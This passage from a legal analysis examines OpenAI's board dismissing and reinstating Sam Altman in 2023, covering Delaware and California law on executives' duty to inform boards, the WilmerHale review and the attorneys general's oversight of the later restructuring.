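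Under this precedent, Altman had almost no chance of persuading a court that the four were wrong to dismiss him. He might have won on procedure, and the court would then have declared that he was still chief executive and a director. But the four could have given 48 hours' notice and voted again, so winning would have helped him only if it gave him time to win over Sutskever.

A section 225 case is fast for litigation but slow compared with the events at OpenAI, where Altman was back in his job in five days. According to McNally's *Be Careful What You Ask For in a Section 225 Case* (2017), such a case can reach trial in 90 days or less. In *Ghatty*, the plaintiffs filed on June 3, had a half-day trial on August 1 and received judgment on October 21.

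Delay would not have counted against Altman as it did against Klaassen. In a text quoted by Field, Altman told Murati he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", but he spent the whole weekend negotiating to return, so the board could hardly have argued that he had accepted the dismissal.

Contract and employment claims were a weaker option. In a Section 225 case, the court decides only who holds office, so Altman would have had to bring these claims separately, most likely in California, where he worked. OpenAI's bylaws let the board remove officers, subject to any rights they had under an employment contract. Any such rights might have entitled Altman to money, but courts do not normally force an organization to keep a chief executive it no longer trusts. Without a fixed-term contract, California's presumption that either side may end a job at any time would have favored OpenAI.

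### Brockman's options

Brockman could have used section 225 to contest the loss of his board seat. The four evidently valued his work and wanted him to stay at the company, so he could have argued that they removed him from the board only because he would have voted for Altman. In *Gassis* the court considered whether directors had acted out of self-interest or to strengthen their control. Removing Brockman strengthened the four's control, but none of them obviously gained anything personally, and a court would probably have accepted that they were trying to protect the nonprofit.

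Brockman could not have won back his position as president, because he had resigned from it. He also could not have sued on Altman's behalf without first regaining his own board seat. In *Gassis*, the court refused to hear the bishop's complaints about other people's seats once it had decided that he had validly lost his own.

### Investors, Microsoft, employees and donors

OpenAI's investors had no vote in the nonprofit. When the Delaware Code (2024) is applied to nonprofits, "stockholders" generally means members. The investors were not members, so they could not use section 225 to challenge the board's decision. They could have sued over their agreements with the company, but they had accepted in writing that the nonprofit was in control and that its mission came before profit.

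Delaware does not allow such agreements to exclude the implied covenant of good faith, an unwritten promise not to act arbitrarily in a way that defeats the bargain's purpose. An investor could have asked the Court of Chancery for damages for breach of this covenant, but would have had difficulty showing that a contract describing the investment as something like a donation also implicitly guaranteed Altman's job.

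Microsoft's position as an investor was the same. It might have sued as a customer if OpenAI had failed to deliver promised technology, but changing the chief executive did not amount to that. Fortune reported in 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to a board seat, and taking it could have given Microsoft more influence. A seventh director would have been present for the vote and could have brought a section 225 case. The removals would still have passed by four votes to three if the same four directors had voted for them.

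Most employees had no legal claim beyond their own pay. They were about to sell some of their shares, which they could not otherwise trade, and the dismissal put this sale in doubt. But that harm came from the reaction to the board's decision, not from a broken promise to the employees. Murati had a stronger position, at least in theory, because California lets a charity's officers sue over a breach of charitable trust, and as interim chief executive she was arguably an officer of the nonprofit. She would still have had to persuade a court that the California statute covers a Delaware charity and that dismissing Altman was a breach.

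Donors would have lacked standing to challenge the dismissal unless they had kept some legal interest in their gifts. The attorneys general of Delaware and California clearly could sue, but they had little to object to. The board said it dismissed Altman because he had made it harder for the directors to supervise the company. Dismissing a chief executive for that reason is one way a charity's directors are supposed to protect its purpose.

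### Challenging the reinstatement

The decision to bring Altman back is easier to attack as a breach of the mission. The best evidence is the board's own statement from that Sunday, quoted by Field, which defended the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Two days later the board agreed to reinstate him. A plaintiff could have argued that the directors knew what the mission required and gave in to threats.

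The directors would have replied that the facts had changed. By Tuesday nearly all the staff were ready to leave, and the nonprofit might soon have controlled a company without researchers. Sutskever testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that he had reversed himself to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Directors are allowed to change their minds, and the business judgment rule protects a decision they make under pressure if they act honestly and know the relevant facts.

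Sutskever may have had a personal interest in the company's survival, since OpenAI's researchers commonly held financial stakes in it. That alone would not have helped a plaintiff much, because D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, the directors Sutskever had treated as independent, were a majority of the four who remained.

The change of directors was the weaker part of the settlement. California Insider reported that Musk's lawyer questioned Altman at the trial about his conditions for returning, which included that the old board leave and that its successors be vetted with Nadella's approval. Choosing new directors was the board's duty. If it let the chief executive and the largest commercial partner decide who would supervise them, a court could find that it had no right to give up that duty. The board could respond that D'Angelo stayed, that the two new directors came from outside OpenAI, and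 that Altman did not immediately regain his seat.

Very few people could have made these arguments. Toner and McCauley had been directors and knew what had happened, but they had agreed to leave. The California rule in *Turner v. Victoria* protects directors who sue before losing their seats, so they would have needed to sue before resigning to benefit from it. They could have claimed under section 225 that they had been forced to resign, but that is hard to prove when a director resigns as part of a negotiated settlement.

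The directors were certainly under pressure. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, as Robison (2023) reported in Fortune. A threat to hold the directors liable for investors' losses would have had little legal basis, because their duty was to the mission. But unpaid or part-time directors may not want to spend years in court proving it.

That left the attorneys general, either of whom could have asked a court to review Altman's reinstatement or the choice of new directors. To win, they would have had to show that his return, which most of the staff wanted, posed an identifiable threat to the mission.

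Musk's lawsuit was the closest thing to a legal challenge. His complaint, which HackerNoon reproduced, alleged that Altman and Microsoft forced a majority of the directors to resign and replaced them with "compliant allies". In April 2026 he asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the company, arguing that courts commonly remove a charity's leaders when they fail to protect its mission (*Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) called the new remedies legally improper and factually unsupported, and accused him of ambushing the defendants just before trial. The claims failed because he had sued too late, so no court has decided whether the settlement of November 2023 breached the directors' duties.

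### The WilmerHale review

The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the previous board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the previous board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. A special committee of the new board then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman.

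The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reported both findings, which are legally compatible because a board with discretion can lawfully dismiss a chief executive whom it could also lawfully have kept. WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal therefore does not mean that the four directors were wrong to remove him. The finding helps defend his reinstatement, because a board that had no duty to dismiss him probably did not breach its duty by taking him back.

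The review carries limited weight on either point because WilmerHale was working for directors who got their seats through the settlement with Altman, and because OpenAI released only a summary. The finding in favor of the old board is more persuasive, since the new board had little reason to want it.

### Staff, capital and computing power

McCauley testified in Musk's case that when she joined the board in 2018 she believed OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She was right in that investors could not outvote the directors, remove them or sue them with much hope of success. But the board controlled only what stayed at OpenAI, and the employees, who were its most valuable part, were free to leave.

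The staff were free to resign, and Nadella's offer removed most of the risk. They would have kept the same chief executive and colleagues, and their new employer had its own supercomputers. The directors had to decide without knowing how many of the 750 who signed the letter would actually leave. Nobody knows even now, since signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs.

The board also lost the executives who might have calmed the staff. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the board explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. Murati's complaints had contributed to the dismissal, but her name came first on the employees' letter. Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could legitimize its decision, and that Murati did not see that her own support would have legitimized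 it. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear also threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

Murati's texts with Altman show that she rehired him while she was interim chief executive. This could not legally have undone his dismissal, because under the bylaws the board elects the officers. She could at most have given him a job that reported to her. But the staff learned from it that the board's own appointee did not accept its decision.

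The employees also had a financial reason to support Altman's return. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that their planned share sale was back on track within days of it. The company also needed new capital as long as it kept building larger models, and one expert told Fortune that the investors' influence came from providing that capital, not from any formal say in governance.

The board's reliance on Microsoft for computing power made all this worse. The company could not quickly replace Microsoft as a supplier, and Microsoft was also offering jobs to its staff. The directors could have tried to continue with a much smaller organization. Another witness at the trial acknowledged that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". On this view, the board could have given up the products and kept a research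 charity. The Charter gives some support to this idea, because in it OpenAI promised to count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI.

Murati seems to have thought the directors were prepared for that outcome. She told Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from AGI. Early on Monday, however, she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed the employees' letter. The three outsiders were still a majority of the four remaining directors and could legally have stayed on without Sutskever's support.

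Refusing to reinstate Altman might not have served the mission any better. If the staff had followed him to Microsoft, he would have been building the same technology with the same people under a board that owed its duties to Microsoft's stockholders. By taking him back, the nonprofit at least kept the legal right to dismiss him again. That right may not have been worth much by then, because everyone at OpenAI had seen the staff threaten to leave and Altman return after the board used it.

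## What a chief executive must tell the board

In a statement Field quotes, the directors who dismissed Altman accused him of a lack of candor that had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". They could dismiss him without showing that he had broken any rule. Whether he had broken one depends on how much a chief executive must volunteer and how much directors must find out for themselves.

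### The duty to volunteer information

In Delaware, an officer's duty to inform the board comes from court decisions and from agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. No Delaware statute lists what an officer must tell the board.

In 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. According to Potter Anderson's *Gantler v. Stephens*, the court had never expressly said so before. Those duties include what Delaware judges have called an "unremitting obligation" to deal candidly with fellow directors, a phrase repeated in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Disclosure Regarding Director’s Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (2020). Altman was both a director and the chief executive, so he had this obligation in both roles.

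The law firm Allen Matkins objects to the formula in *Gantler* because officers are agents of the corporation and directors are not. On this view, which draws on work by the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, an officer's duties come from agency law. Agency law has a specific rule about information, in section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The Restatement is a summary of American law by the lawyers, judges and academics of the American Law Institute. It is not legislation, but courts often follow it. Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if they are material to the agent's duties or the agent has reason to know that the principal would want them. The only exception is where passing on the facts would violate a superior duty to someone else.

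A chief executive is the corporation's agent, and the board acts for the corporation, so the board can expand the chief executive's duty to inform it by specifying what it wants to know. If the directors have asked in writing for notice of every planned release, a chief executive who launches a product without telling them is plainly in breach. Without that request, they have to argue that the chief executive should have known they wanted notice.

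Officers must also report signs of trouble. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), stockholders sued the company's former head of human resources over a culture that, they alleged, condoned sexual harassment. He argued that only directors have a duty of oversight, according to Cadwalader's *The Ramifications of the Delaware Court of Chancery's McDonald's Decision*. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster disagreed, reasoning that directors get timely information only if the officers who run the business day to day collect it and pass it on. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers* explains that officers must report upward credible warnings within their own areas of responsibility. A head of safety has to report what the safety tests show, and a chief executive, who is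 responsible for the whole business, has to report credible warnings from any part of it.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020) is the best guide to which facts are important enough that a chief executive must tell the board. John Haley, the chairman and chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson, was renegotiating a merger with Willis. According to Potter Anderson's *City of Fort Myers General Employees’ Pension Fund v. Haley*, a large Willis stockholder had sent him a proposal that could have raised his pay fivefold after the merger, and he did not tell his board about it. The lower court thought the proposal immaterial and dismissed the stockholders' suit, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. To overcome the business judgment rule on this ground, plaintiffs must show that the executive had a material personal interest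 and did not disclose it, and that a reasonable director would have regarded it as significant in evaluating the deal. Because the test is what a reasonable director would think, it is no defense that the executive believed the board did not need to know.

*Haley* concerned a conflict of interest in a deal the board was voting on. It applies less directly to a chief executive who keeps quiet about a safety problem and gains nothing personally from doing so. A plaintiff suing that executive would rely mainly on section 8.11 and *McDonald's*.

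### What directors can ask for, and what they must set up

Directors can also seek information themselves. Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets any director examine the corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position, and the Court of Chancery can order the corporation to open them if it refuses. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), heard in that court, Jason Kalisman sued his fellow directors at Morgans Hotel Group. An investor called OTK had announced a campaign to replace the board, and Kalisman complained that a board committee then withheld information from him while it tried to postpone the annual meeting and negotiate a deal with a third party. The court held that a director's right to information is "essentially unfettered" and that a company may not choose which of its directors to inform, according to a memo by Wachtell Lipton,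 a law firm that later defended OpenAI against Musk.

A director's right to information has limits. Mondaq's *Information rights of conflicted director* describes a fight between two factions on an entertainment company's board. The court accepted that a company may withhold some material from a director who has become its adversary. *Court Limits Director's Access to Corporate Records* (Pileggi, 2016) reports another case in which the court restricted a director's access. Altman would probably have met the same objection if he had heard about Sutskever's memo and asked to see it. But under *Kalisman*, directors who want to deliberate without a colleague are supposed to form a committee openly, and the independent directors did not tell Altman or Brockman what they were discussing.

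An inspection right also does little to help directors who don't know there is anything to inspect. They mostly depend on what officers tell them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, so they are usually not liable if the chief executive gives them a false report, even though it may harm the mission.

That protection weakens once directors have reason to distrust the reports. Tasha McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice. Directors with those doubts would have had a harder time claiming good faith if they had kept accepting Altman's reports without checking them, so they had a legal as well as a practical reason to act.

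Directors must also make sure that reports reach them. This duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery decision. According to Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Oversight Claim Based on Board’s Response to Red Flags*, directors are liable if they utterly fail to create a reporting system or consciously fail to monitor the one they have.

For years, courts almost always dismissed suits accusing directors of failing to oversee their company at the first stage. The Delaware Supreme Court made it somewhat easier for plaintiffs to get past that stage in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had test results showing contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring anyone to tell it about such results. The court let the case proceed because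 food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar case proceed against Boeing's directors, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's managers had occasionally reported to the board, but mostly when they chose to and with favorable news, and the judge did not accept this as a system for monitoring safety.

OpenAI in 2023 looked more like Blue Bell than like a diversified company. It made AI models, and its mission depended on their being safe, so a court would probably treat model safety as central. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that she was not surprised to learn of a major launch from social media because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). Her testimony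 is damaging to Altman, but it is also awkward for the directors, because a plaintiff could ask what they had done to require regular reports. They could answer that they eventually dismissed the person they held responsible, and that a badly designed reporting system is not the same as an utter failure to have one.

### Applying the rules to a charity and its subsidiary

Delaware's code extends most of its rules for business corporations to nonprofits, including directors' inspection rights and their protection when they rely on officers. The other rules discussed here come from court decisions about ordinary companies. Because *Oberly* applied corporate law to charities, *Gantler* and *Haley* very likely apply to OpenAI's nonprofit too, with the mission in place of the stockholders' interests. The *Caremark* duty probably does as well, though in practice the attorney general would usually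 have to enforce it.

Which facts are material depends on the organization's purpose. A reasonable director of a business might consider a skipped safety review minor if the product was harmless. A director whose duty is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity could consider it significant even if it costs nothing and injures nobody, because it shows how the company would treat a more dangerous product.

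The company is a harder case because it was a partnership and then an LLC until October 2025, and its agreements could reduce its managers' duties. But those agreements put the mission first, and Altman was also chief executive of the nonprofit, so he could hardly have claimed that a duty to the company's investors prevented him from telling the nonprofit's directors what he learned at the company.

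Inspection rights were more limited because they covered the nonprofit's own books. A lone director who wanted the company's test results might have needed a board majority to order their release. Since October 2025 the company has been a corporation, so its officers owe it these duties directly and its own directors can inspect its records. Nonprofit directors who do not sit on the company's board depend on other rights, such as those the restructuring agreements give the chair of the nonprofit's safety committee (SSC).

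### The allegations against Altman

In her first long interview after the dismissal, in May 2024, Toner blamed a pattern of dishonest behavior by Altman, Fortune (2024) reported. She denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. Two years later she, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati testified in Musk's lawsuit. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer told Altman that all four had testified that he lied to them or misled them, and Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that he also testified that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. No court has ruled on who is right, and the allegations differ a good deal in how serious they would be in law.

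OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter and concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", as Robertson and colleagues reported. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication. This cannot be literally true, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were on the board and worked at OpenAI, but it suggests that the complaint went well beyond Toner. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

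Altman's side can reasonably reply that the launch did not seem important enough to report at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, using a model similar to ones that developers could already use, and few people inside or outside the company expected it to become so popular. What came next counts against Altman, though. If the outside directors complained as Zilis described, he knew from then on that they wanted to hear about releases in advance, and section 8.11 would have required him to tell them.

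The directors also complained that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young AI companies. He testified that he had been its general partner temporarily and never received any money from it. He said he took the role because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that appointing someone with equity would have caused tax problems (Lopatto and Field).

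This explains why he held the fund, but not why the directors didn't know about it. They had to know about one another's financial interests to apply OpenAI's rules on conflicts, and most directors would expect to hear about a fund that carries OpenAI's name. Even so, if Altman had nothing to gain, the allegation is weaker than *Haley*, which depends on a material personal interest. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley testified more generally that directors worried about Altman's failure to disclose potential conflicts. One such conflict involved Helion, a nuclear energy company that Altman and Brockman had both invested in and that OpenAI was considering a deal with. Altman testified that he stays out of decisions about companies he has an interest in.

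The best-documented allegation about safety reviews concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed new models. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's senior lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure that the panel reviewed the model, according to The Verge (2026).

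Musk's lawyer asked his expert witness, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released the model with no safety review. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice). If Murati is right, that assumption was wrong because the review took place. Toner and McCauley acknowledged that the release caused no safety problems but saw it as a sign that commercial success was coming first, according to Local News Matters' *Trial reaches halfway mark*.

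Altman's alleged statement was made to Murati, an executive, not to the directors. It shows why they might distrust him, but it is not itself a false report to the board. Toner made a more direct accusation in 2024, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which left it unable to know how well they were working. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI replied that the WilmerHale review had found that the board's decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

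According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the board's relationship with the chief executive and a loss of trust, which is roughly what Toner said. Directors can believe that no current product is dangerous and still refuse to work with a chief executive whose statements about safety they cannot trust. WilmerHale's finding explains why the board acted, but it does not refute Toner's claim that the information the board received was wrong.

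In a related case that worried the directors, Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the panel evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that this model did not pose a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful (TechCrunch). Whether Altman met his duty to inform the board depends mainly on when he learned of the lapse and how soon he told the directors, which the trial coverage does not establish.

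**Statements about other directors.** In October 2023 Toner published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety. McCauley testified that Altman then falsely told another director that she wanted Toner off the board. In testimony excerpted in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever called the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" and said he had at one point supported removing Toner. The alleged wrong is therefore what Altman said about McCauley, not his wish to replace Toner.

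If it happened, this is probably the clearest breach. Directors must be candid with one another, and a false report of a colleague's opinion can change how the others vote. But a court could do less about this allegation than about any of the others, because the attempt failed and Toner kept her seat until the settlement.

### How strong the evidence was in November 2023

The directors had less evidence when they voted than the trial later produced. Sutskever's memo opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony that he had collected evidence for about a year. But most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and two years later he still did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model. The memo also repeated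 a claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from a colleague. The memo suggested several people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever did not recall the board discussing whether to interview them. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that the board's process was rushed because its members were inexperienced.

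The allegations may still be true. Sutskever had reasons to soften his account, because he still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and believed that the company was paying his lawyers. He said he had learned no facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode. Murati's evidence on that episode is firsthand, though she now runs a competing AI company. Toner and McCauley had their own decision to defend. The directors were entitled to dismiss a chief executive on evidence of this quality, because they needed only an informed and honest belief that they could not rely on him. A plaintiff seeking damages from Altman would have needed much stronger evidence.

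### An example: a dangerous capability a week before release

Suppose the company's testers find that a model due for release in a week can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, which earlier models could not do. The nonprofit's board has not scheduled a vote on the release.

The testers are agents of the company, and the result is material to their job, so they must tell their manager promptly. If the head of safety is an officer, *McDonald's* requires that person to pass the warning to the chief executive, which will normally be enough. If the chief executive then orders everyone to keep the result from the board, the head of safety should arguably go to the directors, since Laster imposed the duty on officers so that information would reach the board. No Delaware court has decided how that applies to an AI lab.

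The chief executive has to tell the board about the test result. A reasonable director would regard it as significant, because the board could delay the release, demand stronger safeguards or replace the chief executive. The law sets no deadline in hours, but a report that arrives after the launch is of little use. The chief executive would need to write to the directors by about Thursday to allow for the 48 hours' notice in OpenAI's 2016 bylaws and let them meet over the weekend. The message should include the test result, any disagreement among the staff about it and any planned safeguards. A message that the model has "completed safety testing" would be worse than saying nothing, because it would give the directors a reason to stop asking.

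What follows if the chief executive does not report the result depends mostly on why:

| What the chief executive did | Likely position in law |
|---|---|
| Honestly believed that new safeguards had solved the problem | Probably a breach of the duty to inform, but damages are unlikely |
| Knew that the board would want the result and left it out of the board's papers | Evidence of bad faith, and so of disloyalty |
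| Told a director who asked that there was nothing unusual | A clear breach of the duty of candor |
| Reported the result, after which the board approved the release | No breach by the chief executive, and the business judgment rule normally protects the directors |

The release does not stop automatically in any of these cases. The board has to find out in time and act, or somebody with standing has to persuade a court to intervene within days. Directors who never hear of the result can usually rely on the reports they did receive, but if they hear a rumor of it from an employee and decide not to ask, they risk a claim that they consciously ignored a warning.

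These rules also do not require the company to run the test, to share every result with the board or to pause while the directors think. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes a little further. It requires large developers to let employees report catastrophic risks anonymously and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a release is a week away, the directors may not see a report until months after it.

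Academics and campaigners have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar, argues that developers of the most advanced models need an internal audit team that is independent of management and reports directly to the board. Not for Private Gain has a similar aim in proposing that OpenAI's board get its own staff and budget. Schizer's testimony described the customary practices of nonprofits, not existing law. He gave it as Musk's paid expert, at $1,500 an hour, on facts he was told to assume. McCauley went further than any of them. She testified that leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal" when the public good was at stake, and that OpenAI's failures were a reason for stronger government regulation (TechCrunch).

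### Why boards dismiss and seldom sue

When a chief executive withholds information, the board's usual remedy is dismissal, because it requires only enough votes and a valid procedure. The directors do not have to prove a breach, a loss or a motive.

An officer is liable for damages for an oversight failure only if the plaintiff shows bad faith, according to LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief*. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win. The claims in *McDonald's* failed, as these claims typically do. In March 2023, five weeks after ruling that officers have a duty of oversight, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged bad faith, according to JD Supra. The claim against the head of human resources then failed because it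 belonged to the company, and the stockholders could not show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue him.

The exceptions involved deaths and large, measurable losses. Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, and Boeing's insurers paid.

A charity has even more trouble showing a loss. Suppose a court found that Altman should have told the board about ChatGPT before the launch. ChatGPT went on to make OpenAI enormously valuable, and by the time of the trial the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion, according to The Mendocino Voice. OpenAI's lawyer asked Schizer whether the nonprofit lacked the money for any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its job, but he was talking about the deals with Microsoft, not about the board being uninformed. When a chief executive isn't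 candid, the directors lose the chance to say no, and a court cannot easily put a dollar value on that. Courts can also make a disloyal agent give up pay, but Altman had no equity in OpenAI to forfeit.

A board that dismisses its chief executive needs evidence that will persuade people who are not judges. Murati, whose complaints had helped start the process, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about its reasons (Robertson and colleagues). Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why. Before voting, the directors could have interviewed Kwon and asked for the safety panel's records, and so learned within a day or two whether the panel had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever testified that he kept the discussions secret because, if Altman had learned of them,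 "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

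## 2024 to 2025: the attorneys general and the attempt to end nonprofit control

After November 2023 the nonprofit still had the legal right to replace whoever ran the company. On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a plan that would end that right. The company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the company for PBC shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

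OpenAI's main reason for trying to end nonprofit control was that it needed to raise more money. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By late 2024 the major AI companies were investing hundreds of billions, and OpenAI wrote that investors at that scale needed conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

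OpenAI had already promised some investors that they could have their money back if it did not convert within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). In March 2025 OpenAI completed a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, but Fortune reported that it would get the full amount only if it restructured by the end of the year.

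### What the nonprofit would have lost

Under the existing structure, the nonprofit could choose the chief executive or hold back a model without weighing investors' returns. The December plan would have left it with shares but no control. If its directors thought a release was dangerous, they could have said so publicly or sold the nonprofit's shares, but they could not have stopped the release.

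The mission would have been the PBC's stated public benefit, but Delaware's PBC statute requires directors to balance that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the business affects. The San Francisco Foundation and other California groups noted in their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the statute gives directors no duty to the public and lets only stockholders with a substantial holding sue over the balancing. According to *Not for Private Gain*, no reported case in the decade since Delaware passed the law shows a stockholder enforcing a PBC's public benefit. The nonprofit would probably have held enough stock to sue, but only over the directors' failure to balance these interests, not over a failure to put the mission first.

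If the nonprofit had given up control, the attorneys general could no longer have used charity law to oversee the company, because that law applies to the company only through the nonprofit's control. They could still have supervised the nonprofit's grants and its management of its shares, but people with no duty to the charity would have made the decisions about models. The attorneys general therefore had to act before the deal closed.

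### What the attorneys general can do

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was the first to act. In an October 2024 letter citing press reports of a conversion, she asked OpenAI's lawyers to let her review the terms of any deal before it closed. She wrote that the nonprofit's beneficiaries had an interest in ensuring that charitable assets did not pass to private interests "without due consideration", Axios reported. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reports that she disclosed the investigation in a brief in Musk's lawsuit. The brief is dated three days after OpenAI announced its plan.

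California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can use a more detailed statute, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. It lets him investigate whether a charity is carrying out the purposes in its articles, and make people testify under oath and produce records without suing first. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* quotes the Act's definition of a charitable corporation, which includes an out-of-state corporation "doing business or holding property in this State" for charitable purposes. OpenAI's nonprofit easily meets that definition, since it registered to do business in California in January 2016.

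| Power | Basis in California | Basis in Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Supervision Act (Government Code section 12588) | Common law, as representative of the beneficiaries |
| Demand documents and testimony | Section 12588 | Jennings began with a written request; a lawsuit would add court-ordered disclosure |
| Object to a transfer of assets | Common law on charitable trusts, which section 12591 preserves. Corporations Code section 5913 requires the charity to report certain transfers | *Oberly*: a transaction that threatens the purpose is beyond the charity's powers |
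| Sue for breach | Section 12598 and common law, as in *Holt* | Common law, as in *Oberly* |
| Seek removal of directors | Corporations Code section 5223, for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or certain breaches of duty | The Court of Chancery's general powers. In *Oberly* the attorney general asked for additional independent directors and lost |

The two sections of California's Corporations Code are the least certain to apply, for the same reason as section 5142. The foundations argued that California law should govern OpenAI's charitable assets anyway. They cited *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California appeals court recognized an exception to the internal affairs doctrine for cases where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. In their view, Delaware law covers matters such as bylaws and board meetings, but California has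 the closer connection to assets the nonprofit built up while operating there.

OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point, writing that doing so was of little use while OpenAI was cooperating with both offices. This was probably sensible, because winning would have annoyed Bonta and still left OpenAI facing Jennings, whose authority under *Oberly* nobody disputes.

In practice, the restructuring needed Bonta's approval, and news reports often described it that way, as in The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). The legal position was looser. OpenAI's lawyers noted that the California statute behind earlier interventions in nonprofit conversions covers only charities that run health facilities. For an AI lab, approval amounted to the attorney general deciding not to sue. OpenAI still had good reason to want that decision in writing,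 because under *Oberly*, an attorney general who lets a conflicted transaction pass has effectively ratified it.

### The case against giving up control

The foundations filed their petition with Bonta on April 9, 2025, as part of a coalition of more than 50 California groups. They asked him to sue to halt the restructuring, obtain a full accounting of the nonprofit's assets and transfer those assets to charities independent of OpenAI. Their model was California's response when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies in the 1990s. Regulators required those providers to fund independent foundations with the full value of their charitable assets. Two of the signatories, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, were created this way.

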